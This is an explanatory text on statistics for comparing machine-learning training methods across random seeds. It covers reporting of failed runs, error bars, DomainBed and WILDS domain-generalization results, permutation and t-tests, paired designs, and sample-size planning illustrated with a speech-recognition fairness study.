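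The paper should also state how many runs the researchers planned, how many they completed and how many failed. Leaving out failures can make a result look better, as with Choi and colleagues' detector, which averaged 88 percent over all runs but about 97 percent over the successful ones. Fixing the plan in advance makes such omissions visible. For *Memory or a Clock?*, a file written before the first run gave the rule for choosing all 30 seeds. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* fixed its main outcome as test accuracy after the last epoch, which rules out picking each run's best epoch afterwards.

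The median and a few quantiles describe a lopsided distribution better than a mean and standard deviation. A confidence interval for the median needs no assumption about the distribution's shape, since each run is equally likely to fall above or below the median. With six runs, the interval from the lowest score to the highest contains the true median 97 percent of the time, because it misses only if all six scores fall on the same side of the median. With ten runs, the interval from the second-lowest score to the second-highest contains it 98 percent of the time.

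A cumulative plot shows the whole distribution by giving, for each score, the share of runs at or below it. Two peaks in the distribution appear as two steep sections with a flat stretch between them. A reader can also look up the share of runs below any minimum acceptable score.

If a paper examines one model in detail, it should say how the researchers chose it. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) reports a mean test accuracy of 22.6 percent over ten seeds and analyzes the model with validation accuracy closest to the median. Four seeds tied, so the researchers chose the one with test accuracy closest to the median rather than the one with the highest.

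Error bars need a label with the statistic they show and what changed between runs. The five runs of the invented configuration could appear as 66 ± 5 (standard deviation), 66 ± 2.2 (standard error) or 66 ± 6.2 (95 percent confidence interval). According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, papers sometimes leave it unclear which statistic they show.

### What conferences require

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers without its checklist, but authors may answer "no" to the question about error bars if they give a reason, such as the compute required. NeurIPS asks authors to state what varied, how they calculated the error bars, and whether these show a standard deviation or a standard error. It also asks whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. Recht (2025) recounts in *standard error of what now*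 that the instructions on error bars became this detailed in 2024.

The guidelines set no minimum number of runs. They recommend reporting error bars as two standard deviations or standard errors, rather than as a 96 percent confidence interval, unless someone has checked that the errors follow a bell curve. Even when they do, the interval within two standard errors of the measured mean contains the true mean only 88 percent of the time with five runs and 82 percent with three.

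Other conferences ask for different details. IJCAI's 2026 guidelines cover the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter and the criterion for choosing among them. AAAI's 2023 *Reproducibility Checklist* asked whether a paper states the number of runs behind each result. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and for summary statistics such as the mean and variance.

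Disclosure helps readers notice a lucky result, and a benchmark's rules can also make a single lucky run less useful. Picard describes the DAWN benchmark, a speed competition that required 50 runs of each CIFAR-10 entry, with at least half of them above 94 percent accuracy.

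## Domain generalization benchmarks: comparing training methods

Many comparisons of training methods on shifted data come from the field of domain generalization. Researchers train a model on several domains, or sources of data, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, then test it on a domain that was not in the training data, such as sketches. They have proposed more than thirty specialized training methods. The baseline is standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average error over the pooled examples from all the training domains.

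### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets. Their software, DomainBed, holds out each domain in turn and puts every method through the same procedure:

1. Draw 20 random hyperparameter settings and train a model with each.
2. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed selection rule.
3. Measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
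4. Do all of this three times in total, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits each time.

The study trained 45,900 networks, but each method has only three results per held-out domain, because a whole hyperparameter search produces one result.

The selection rule matters because a developer normally has no data from the test domain. DomainBed offers three rules. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out leaves out each training domain in turn and tests each setting on it. The oracle rule uses examples from the test domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it valid for comparing methods. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and four of the other methods.

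| Method | Training-domain validation (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Oracle (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

CORAL and MMD train the network to produce internal features with similar statistics in every domain. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and IRM aims to learn features for which the same classifier works best in every domain. None of the eight methods beat ERM by more than a point under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and ERM did better on all four. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that the specialized methods might gain from these too.

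Three repetitions are enough to show that CORAL has no large average advantage over ERM on these seven datasets, but too few to show whether CORAL, Mixup or ERM is best. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches, CORAL scored 86.0 percent with a standard error of 0.2, and ERM scored 85.7 with a standard error of 0.5. The 95 percent interval for CORAL's advantage runs from about −1.6 to 2.2 points. Averaging over all seven datasets narrows it to about −0.2 to 0.6, if the errors on different datasets are independent. Three repetitions are also enough to detect large differences, such as the one on DomainNet, where DRO scored 33.7 percent and ERM 41.2, each with a standard error of 0.2.

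More recent work mostly agrees. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a finding that ERM++, a better-tuned version of standard training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compared nine methods on video and audio with three seeds each. Two specialized methods took the top two places with every seed, while most middle-ranked methods changed places between seeds. The paper concludes that the specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM.

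Comparing a method with someone else's published baseline adds further problems. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists accuracies on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. The published figures are 56.4 percent for IB-ERM and 46.1 percent for ERM, a gap of 10.3 points. In the paper's own training runs, IB-ERM scored 50.3 percent and ERM 49.0 percent, a gap of 1.3 points. Different selection rules could account for much of the change in the gap, since in DomainBed the oracle rule alone raised ERM's accuracy on TerraIncognita from 47.2 to 52.7 percent.

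### WILDS and the hospital task

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and new types of molecule. On every dataset, models trained with standard methods did substantially worse out-of-distribution than in-distribution, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap. The goal for some datasets is high average accuracy on new domains, while for others it is high accuracy on the worst-performing domain seen in training, such as the region where a model is least accurate on satellite images.

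In the Camelyon17 task, a model decides whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumor tissue. The data come from five hospitals, three for training, one for validation under shift and one for the final test. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that one model trained in the standard way correctly classified 96.6 percent of new patches from the training hospitals, but only 78.7 and 67.3 percent from the other two. For the test hospital's 85,054 patches, the binomial formula gives test-set noise of about 0.2 points. The real uncertainty is larger because all five hospitals together supplied only 50 slides, and patches from the same slide tend to be easy or hard together.

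*Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) found a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance on Camelyon17. Choosing a model by its in-distribution score may therefore lead to worse out-of-distribution performance on this task. Researchers who compare two methods on it should use the same selection rule for both and report it.

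### Three tests on the same scores

Suppose a researcher compares method A, the invented configuration from the first section, with a new method B. Each method has five runs, scored by OOD accuracy.

| Seed | Method A (%) | Method B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67 | 76 |
| 2 | 59 | 71 |
| 3 | 66 | 69 |
| 4 | 73 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 | 73 |
| Mean | 66 | 72 |

Method B is 6 points better on average. The variances are 25 for A and 7 for B, so the standard error of the difference is √(25/5 + 7/5), or 2.5 points.

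Welch's t-test divides the difference by its standard error, which gives t = 2.37, and compares the result with a t-distribution. Unlike Student's t-test, it does not assume that the two methods have the same spread. The p-value is 0.055, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 12.2 points.

A permutation test does not require the scores to follow a bell curve. If the methods had the same distribution of scores, every set of five scores from the ten would be equally likely to belong to B. There are 252 such sets, and 14 of them produce a gap of at least 6 points in either direction, so the p-value is 14/252, or 0.056.

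Bootstrapping each method's runs gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.4 points for the difference. This interval excludes zero only because bootstrap intervals are too narrow with five runs, as they were with five BERT checkpoints. Welch's interval is the better choice with so few runs, unless the scores clearly have two peaks. B looks better in all three results, though by an uncertain amount, and a p-value of 0.055 is not evidence of no difference.

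### The smallest possible p-value

With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores between the two methods. The strongest possible result is that all three runs of one method beat all three runs of the other. Two of the 20 divisions are this extreme, one favoring each method, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. The table also covers paired runs, where the test either swaps or keeps the two scores in each pair, so n pairs give 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes.

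| Runs per method | Ways to divide the scores | Smallest p, separate runs | Smallest p, paired runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

Welch's test can give a smaller p-value with three runs, but only by assuming that the scores are normally distributed, and three scores are too few to check this.

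Some researchers pool results across benchmarks to get more pairs for a significance test. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes three seeds as too few for a test and instead treats six benchmarks with three seeds each as 18 independent pairs. Its method wins at least 15 of the 18 against every competitor. If the pairs were independent, a sign test on 15 wins would give a one-sided p-value of 0.004. But the six benchmark scores from one run share that run's random variation. If they all rose and fell together, there would be only three independent pairs, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/8. The effective number of independent pairs is probably between three and 18.

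*Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) better justifies its 12 pairs per dataset. It adds its technique to four training methods with three seeds each, so every pair comes from separate training runs. The test then assesses the technique's average benefit across those four methods on that dataset.

Statistically significant differences can also appear between identical methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same settings and different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five, and a t-test averaged over the whole course of training showed a significant difference (p = 0.0016). If the two average curves had been labeled as different methods, a reader would have concluded that one was better. The example does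 not show how often this happens. A valid test on one random split would give a p-value below 0.05 only 5 percent of the time. However, ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and someone who chooses the split after seeing the results can pick one with a large gap.

### When pairing by seed helps

If the scores of methods A and B have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation ρ across pairs, the variance of the difference within a pair is

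σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Pairing helps when ρ is positive, which requires the two methods to share something that affects both in the same way, such as a randomly drawn training set, a pretrained checkpoint or a held-out domain. Sharing a seed number may not be enough. If the architectures differ, the same random numbers fill different weights. If one method uses extra random numbers, for example to blend images, the data order may differ from then on. Even with the same initial weights and data order, training can amplify the difference between the methods until the runs have little in common.

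In the invented example, the scores have a correlation of only 0.06 across seeds, and a paired analysis gives an interval from −0.9 to 12.9 points, slightly wider than Welch's. If the same ten scores had been paired in rank order, the correlation would be 0.96 and the interval would run from 2.8 to 9.2. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt because, they argue, useless pairing does no harm. With few runs it does a little harm, because five pairs leave four degrees of freedom instead of up to eight, which raises the t multiplier from 2.31 to 2.78. The researcher should decide on pairing in advance, based on what the runs share, rather than choose the analysis with the lower p-value.

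Sharing an entire trained network doesn't guarantee highly correlated scores either. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, tested seven OOD detectors, which try to recognize inputs unlike the training data. Each detector used the same ten networks, trained with different seeds. The networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, but one detector's score varied by 50 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Depending on the seed, it was the best or the worst of the seven. Detectors that used the networks' final outputs were less sensitive to the seed, so subtracting their scores from that detector's could not cancel most of its variation.

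### How often one method beats the other

A p-value does not show whether a difference is large enough to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a run of the new method beats a run of the old one. If the methods are equally good, this probability is 0.5. They recommend 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful improvement, because it separated noise from published improvements well on their five tasks.

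The researcher trains both methods in pairs, computes the share of pairs that the new method wins, and bootstraps the pairs to get a 95 percent interval. If the lower end is 0.5 or less, the result could be noise. If the upper end is 0.75 or less, the improvement is too small to matter. Otherwise, the researcher accepts the new method. In the invented example, B wins four pairs out of five, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 1, so five pairs are not enough for a conclusion.

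For a threshold γ, Bouthillier and colleagues calculate the number of runs per method as

((z_α + z_β) / (√6 × (γ − ½)))²

Here z_α and z_β depend on the accepted rates of false positives and false negatives. At 5 percent each, both are 1.645, and a γ of 0.75 requires 29 runs of each method. A γ of 0.6 requires 181. The formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of one method with every run of the other. A test that pairs the runs and counts only which method wins each pair uses less of the information, and its formula gives about 44 pairs for a γ of 0.75.

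In simulations with 50 runs per method, the rule had about 5 percent false positives and 30 percent false negatives. Comparing a single run of each method gave about 10 percent false positives and 75 percent false negatives. A test that required the averages to differ by at least a typical published improvement, about two standard deviations, missed around 90 percent of meaningful differences.

A method can pass this rule even when its true probability of winning is below 0.75, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed the threshold. The improvement needed to pass also depends on the spread across seeds. If both methods' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations. With a spread of 0.2 points, an improvement of 0.2 points qualifies. With a spread of 5 points, a real improvement of 3 points does not,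 although someone who retrains often would benefit from it. Researchers should therefore also report the difference in points.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared methods for recognizing activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. The strongest alternative to plain ERM was ERM++. Its average gain of 0.8 points was not significant, and it beat plain ERM in 52.9 percent of runs. By the formula above, distinguishing that rate from 50 percent would take over 2,000 runs of each method.

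Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested five OOD detectors 1,000 times on each of several image datasets. Each time, they changed the seed and randomly chose which classes to leave out of training and treat as unfamiliar. They then drew five results per detector from this pool, noted which detector had the best average, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Three of the five detectors each had a substantial chance of having the best average, so an ordinary five-run study could have named any of those three as the best.

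For some pairs of detectors, Welch's test found no significant difference even after 1,000 runs each. The test is sensitive at that sample size: with equal spreads, the 95 percent interval has a margin of only about 0.09 standard deviations. If two detectors differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the better one wins about 53 percent of the time, which few users would notice. Only six pairings reached significance within five runs. Kirchheim and colleagues counted the runs needed until the test showed a difference. Stopping at the first significant result raises the rate of false positives, so chance may have contributed to some of those six results.

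### Many methods and many datasets

DomainBed compares eight methods with ERM on seven datasets, which makes 56 comparisons for each selection rule. If no method differed from ERM, tests at the 5 percent level would produce 2.8 significant results on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. This lowers the threshold to 0.0009, which a permutation test can reach only with at least seven runs per method. Comparing only overall averages leaves eight comparisons and a threshold of 0.006, which is still just below the smallest p-value possible with five runs per method.

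Testing across datasets requires fewer comparisons. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between two methods, one per dataset, by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. With training-domain validation, CORAL beat ERM on five of the seven DomainBed datasets, but the test gives a p-value of 0.47. The sample size is the number of datasets, and Bouthillier and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers typically use three to five. With five, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.06. With so few datasets, they consider it more practical to test each one separately, correct for multiple comparisons, and accept a method only if it improves on all of them.

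### More seeds or more shifts

Suppose that a researcher compares two methods on D test domains and trains each method R times per domain. Let τ be the standard deviation, across domains, of the true difference between the methods. If the domains are a random sample of those that matter, the variance of the average difference is

τ²/D + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(D·R)

More seeds reduce only the second term. DomainBed's results for IRM show how large the first can be. With the oracle rule, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially colored digits, and lost by 5.6 points on DomainNet. Its average over seven datasets was almost the same as ERM's. The standard error of the average difference is about 0.3 points if the seven datasets are treated as fixed, but about 2.1 points if they are treated as a sample from a wider range of shifts. Nearly all of the 2.1 points would remain even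 with unlimited training runs. That figure is only a rough guide because the datasets are not a random sample, but IRM would have ranked well below ERM on a benchmark without Colored MNIST.

Koh and colleagues similarly warn that a method that works on one kind of shift may not work on another, citing a technique that improves robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduces it on satellite images. For Camelyon17, D is 1, because the final test uses a single hospital. A hundred seeds would give a precise estimate of which method does better at that hospital but little evidence about which does better at others. *DGSAM* (2025), which follows the DomainBed procedure, reports separate standard deviations across test domains and across runs.

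*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a simple case in which running more seeds would not reveal a model's failures. One model has an error rate of 30 percent in every domain. Another makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error rate of 50 percent in the rest. ERM selects the second model because its average error is 25 percent. If a benchmark has only one randomly chosen test domain, there is an even chance that the second model makes no errors on it, and the result would be the same with every seed. With five randomly chosen test domains, the chance of missing the problem falls to 1 in 32.

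When every test domain needs its own training runs, as in DomainBed, each method takes D·R runs in total. If that total is fixed, increasing D shrinks the first term of the formula and leaves the second unchanged. Two runs on each of ten domains therefore give a more precise average than ten runs on each of two. In a benchmark like WILDS, adding test domains requires no extra training runs, because researchers can test the same trained models on all of them.

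## A speech recognizer with six seeds: planning the number of runs

A researcher who compares two training methods has to choose the number of runs before knowing how much the results will vary. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy measured this variation for a speech recognizer and calculated how many runs a comparison would need.

The study used Granite-Speech-2B, which compresses a recording into audio tokens and passes them to a language model that writes the transcript. It covered five compression settings, from 168 tokens per ten seconds of speech down to 63. Every fine-tuning run started from the same released weights and made one pass through 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The study used six seeds at the released model's setting, three each at the weakest and strongest compression, and one at each of the other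 two settings.

Across the six seeds, the word error rate (mistakes as a share of the words spoken) spanned 0.04 percentage points on new LibriSpeech recordings and 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. For an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, trained with three seeds, the error rate spanned 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

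### Seed against compression

Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied how much the recognizer's error rate differs between groups of speakers. They tested it on Fair-Speech, which labels recordings by the speaker's ethnicity, age, gender and other characteristics. One of their measures, the max–min ratio, divides the highest group error rate by the lowest. Another, the normalized gap, divides the difference between those two rates by the overall error rate.

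At every compression setting, the recognizer's error rate was higher for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. At the released setting, their error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. The usual 95 percent interval, computed by resampling the recordings for a single model, was only 1.76 points wide.

Three compression settings were each run with the same three seeds, giving a crossed design with nine runs. The seed accounted for 85.3 percent of the variation in the study's primary metric, the normalized gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3 percent. In contrast, compression accounted for 87.5 percent of the variation in the normalized gap for gender and 90.8 percent for age, while the seed accounted for 9.4 and 4.9 percent.

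The paper gives a p-value of 0.009 for the seed's effect on the primary metric, from a permutation test that shuffles the seed labels within each setting. Nine runs allow only 36 distinguishable shuffles, so this test cannot give a p-value below 1/36, or about 0.028. The published value may come from a larger set of 12 runs. An F-test on the nine runs, which assumes normally distributed noise, gives about 0.005. The effect is probably real, but three seeds give only a rough estimate of its share of the variation.

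More test data barely reduced the spread across seeds. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of Common Voice recordings with labeled accents from 2,333 to 8,998. This made the interval for one model's max–min ratio nine times narrower, partly because the smallest accent group had contained only 51 recordings. The ratio's standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. The ratio's correlation with the overall error rate was 0.94, so most of its variation came from differences in the models' overall accuracy. The primary metric depended much less on overall accuracy.

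More training data did weaken the seed's influence. With 460 hours, the seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 combinations of speaker characteristic and metric. With another 500 hours of more varied recordings, it did so in only 6. The amount of data cannot fully explain the drop, because the spread across seeds had grown by 37 percent when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours.

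### Deriving the sample size

Suppose a researcher trains two methods n times each, and both have a standard deviation of σ across seeds. The standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n). A test at the 5 percent level detects a difference when the averages differ by more than 1.96 standard errors.

If the true gap is δ, the observed gap follows a bell curve centered on δ. Eighty percent of that curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below δ. For 80 percent power, that point must coincide with the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

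n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models with reinforcement learning, applies the formula to a seed spread of 5 points. Each method then needs 16 runs to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points.

The researcher must measure the spread on the same shifted test used in the comparison. A pilot study of the speech recognizer on LibriSpeech alone would give a spread about 200 times too small for Common Voice. Since n is proportional to σ², the calculated number of runs would be too small by a factor of more than 40,000.

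Using the six seeds at the released setting, Ginjala and colleagues calculated the following requirements for 460 hours of training data.

| Metric | Seed spread | Runs per method to detect a difference of 0.5 | Runs per method to detect a difference of 1 | Threshold for two single runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 0.108 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Ethnicity, max–min ratio | 0.278 | 5 | 2 | 0.77 |
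| Accent, max–min ratio | 1.219 | 94 | 24 | 3.38 |
| Gender, max–min ratio | 0.193 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |

For the ethnicity ratio, 15.7 × 0.278²/0.5² is 4.9, which rounds up to 5. For the accent ratio, 15.7 × 1.219²/0.5² is 93.3, which rounds up to 94.

### Small numbers of runs

The formula treats σ as known. A t-test does not, so its threshold is higher than 1.96 and it needs more runs.

| True difference, as a multiple of σ | Runs per method, formula | Runs per method, t-test |
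| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports thousands of simulations of such tests. With three runs per method and a true difference of 2σ, the formula's assumptions imply 69 percent power, but the ordinary t-test detected the difference in only 47 percent of simulations and Welch's t-test in 37 percent. With five runs, the assumptions imply 89 percent, and the tests reached 79 and 77 percent.

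The single-run entries in the speech study's table therefore cannot support a test by themselves, because one run per method gives no information about the spread. A test would have to take the spread from the earlier six runs and assume that the new method varies just as much. A difference of 0.5 in the normalized ethnicity gap is about 4.6 times the estimated spread. If that estimate is right, a t-test would detect the difference about 66 percent of the time with two runs per method and 98 percent of the time with three.

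Five runs per method are enough to detect only large differences. In *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026), Ginjala and colleagues trained speech recognizers for Garhwali, a language of northern India, and report that several claimed improvements did not replicate with five seeds. The benefits of a strong pretrained encoder and of varying the speed of the training recordings did replicate. Five unpaired runs per method have roughly 80 percent power only for differences of at least 2σ, so such an experiment could also miss smaller real improvements.

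Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed. If the two methods' scores have correlation ρ across seeds, the number of pairs needed is about 15.7(1 − ρ)σ²/δ². *Memory or a Clock?* gives an equivalent formula that uses the variance of the difference within a pair. In the speech study, the nine-run decomposition implies a correlation of about 0.9 between compression settings on the primary metric, so a paired comparison would need only about a tenth as many runs. The correlation is probably high because runs with the same seed started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. However, the estimate is based on only three seeds, and pairing does not always help. In two comparisons of small image classifiers in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, scores from the same seed had a slightly negative correlation,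 so a paired experiment would have needed more runs than an unpaired one.

### Comparing two single runs

Published comparisons often use only one run of each system. The difference between two runs of the same configuration has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so it will exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, only 5 percent of the time. For the normalized ethnicity gap, this threshold is 2.77 × 0.108, or 0.30. If two systems differ by less than this, there is little reason to think the difference reflects more than the seed.

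If the true difference were exactly 2.77σ, the observed difference would exceed this threshold only half the time. For an 80 percent chance of exceeding it, the true difference must be 2.80 × √2 × σ, or about 3.96σ, which is 0.43 for this metric.

The threshold also assumes that σ is known. If σ is estimated from six runs, the multiplier from the t-distribution is 2.57 instead of 1.96, and the threshold rises to nearly 0.4. Even this higher threshold assumes that the other system's results vary as much from seed to seed, which cannot be checked with only one run of that system.

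### Showing that two methods perform equally well

A researcher may instead want to show that a method performs as well as one that needs more resources. They can use an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference does not show that the two perform equally well. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

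The interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way. If the methods are truly equal, the observed difference will be within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80 percent of the time. For 80 percent power, δ must therefore be 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

n ≈ 17.1σ²/δ²

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* applies this to two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The researchers had scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well they separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and had chosen an equivalence margin of 0.01. Given the spread in those runs, the experiment had only about a 3 percent chance of showing equivalence even if the methods were identical. It would have needed 12 runs per method in that case, and about 42 if the true difference equaled the observed difference of 0.0056.

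The number of runs needed can vary widely even when the training recipe stays the same. For the MultiBERTs models, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on MNLI and 6.1 points on RTE, a smaller test of whether one text implies another. With a margin of one point, the formula gives 3 runs per method for MNLI and 636 for RTE. The paper recommends at least five runs whenever the formula gives fewer, because the formula was unreliable below that number in its simulations.

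The σ in this calculation should be the observed standard deviation across runs on the shared test set. It already includes any test-set noise that makes the runs differ, so adding binomial noise would count that noise twice and overstate the number of runs needed. On a test of film reviews, this would have raised the number from 5 to 20.

### The uncertainty left by a pilot

A pilot is a small set of runs that a researcher uses to estimate σ before planning the main experiment. If scores follow a bell curve, six runs give a 95 percent interval for σ from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. The required number of runs is proportional to σ², so it could be from 0.39 to 6.0 times the number calculated from the pilot.

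The number of runs needed per method for the accent ratio, estimated at 94, could therefore be anywhere from roughly 37 to 570. (The published standard deviations include a small upward correction for the number of seeds, and removing it would lower both ends of this range by about a tenth.) The number needed for the ethnicity ratio, estimated at 5, could be anywhere from 2 to 30. Ginjala and colleagues say their figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and they take the 94 to mean more runs than anyone will do.

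The table shows how a larger pilot would narrow the range if the estimate of σ stayed the same. The last column uses a value that the true σ² has a 20 percent chance of exceeding, assuming a normal distribution.

| Runs in the pilot | 95% range for a calculated requirement of 94 | Requirement using the upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25 to 3,700 | 420 |
| 6 | 37 to 570 | 200 |
| 10 | 44 to 310 | 157 |
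| 20 | 54 to 200 | 130 |
| 50 | 66 to 146 | 114 |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. A pilot of that size is much better than one of three seeds, but the number of runs needed could still be more than three times the number calculated from it.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* simulated the whole procedure with its collection of 1,000 CIFAR-10 models. Each simulated researcher took a pilot of five runs per method, calculated the number of runs needed for 80 percent power, and then did an equivalence test on that many new runs. The tests succeeded only 60 or 66 percent of the time, depending on the margin. Two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs.

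One reason is that a variance estimated from a few runs is more often too low than too high. The other is that these models had a long lower tail. Ten pilot runs included none of the worst 5 percent of seeds about 60 percent of the time, as expected from the formula for missing a rare outcome. Planning on the 80 percent upper bound raised the success rate to between 78 and 80 percent but required about one and a half times as many runs. This works less well when a small share of runs fails completely, because a pilot with no failures gives an upper bound that is far too low.

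### Pooling pilots

Researchers can also pool the variances of several configurations by averaging them, weighting each by its number of runs minus one. Four configurations with five runs each give 16 degrees of freedom, compared with five for a single pilot of six runs. The 95 percent range for a calculated requirement of 94 runs would then be about 52 to 220.

Pooling works only if the configurations have similar spreads. In the speech study, the number of runs needed to detect a difference of 0.5 in the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one when the training data grew to 960 hours, which means the spread fell by more than half. Pooling those two configurations would give a poor estimate for both. The MNLI and RTE results show that researchers should not pool different test sets either.

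The runs should also have different seeds. The speech study has three more runs at each of two other compression settings, but these add little information about how much results vary between seeds. They reuse three of the original seeds, and on the primary metric a seed had nearly the same effect at every setting. Counting them as independent runs would raise the degrees of freedom from five to nine, which would overstate the information they add.

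### Adding runs in batches

A researcher who is unsure of σ may prefer to start with a few runs and add more as needed. But testing at the 5 percent level after every batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate, to about 14 percent with five equal batches.

Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, propose a stopping rule for reinforcement learning that limits the total rate. For two methods, it works as follows:

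1. Before starting, choose the number of runs per batch, N, and the maximum number of batches, K.
2. Train each method N times.
3. Do a permutation test on all the scores so far, shuffling them within each batch. The chance of a first false positive at this step may be at most 0.05/K.
4. Stop if the test finds a difference. Otherwise, train another batch, up to the maximum.

With six batches of five runs per method, the test after each batch can use a significance threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The smallest possible p-value for five runs against five is 0.0079, so the researcher can stop after the first batch only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The experiment may therefore take anywhere from 5 runs per method, if the difference is large, to 30 if it is small.

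Mathieu and colleagues compared SAC, a method for training simulated robots, with three other methods. Five runs per method were enough to distinguish SAC from a method called PPO on one robot, but 30 were not enough on another. The paper describes SAC and PPO as performing equally on the second robot, but a difference smaller than 0.7σ could easily remain. An ordinary test with 30 runs per method has 80 percent power only for differences of at least that size, and splitting the false-positive rate over several tests reduces the power somewhat.

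The rule's guarantee is exact for methods with identical score distributions. It is only approximate for two methods with the same average but different spreads, and Mathieu and colleagues advise choosing N and K so that N × K is at least 30. They also caution that very small batches can give wrong results.

A pilot raises a similar problem if its runs also count in the final test, because their scores have influenced the sample size. The simplest solution is to use the pilot only for planning. Another is to fix the total number of runs in advance, as *Memory or a Clock?* did with its 30 seeds, three of which served as the pilot.

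### Skewed scores

The sample-size formulas assume that the averages roughly follow a bell curve and that the test has the stated false-positive rate. Colas and colleagues checked the second assumption by simulating methods with equal averages but differently shaped score distributions. When they compared a bell curve with a skewed distribution that had twice the standard deviation, t-tests at the 5 percent level gave false positives about 10 percent of the time, even with large samples.

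Rank tests such as the Mann–Whitney test did worse, and their false-positive rate rose with more runs. The simulated methods had equal medians in this case, but a rank test checks whether a run of one method beats a run of the other more or less than half the time. That can happen when the distributions have different shapes, and a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect the difference.

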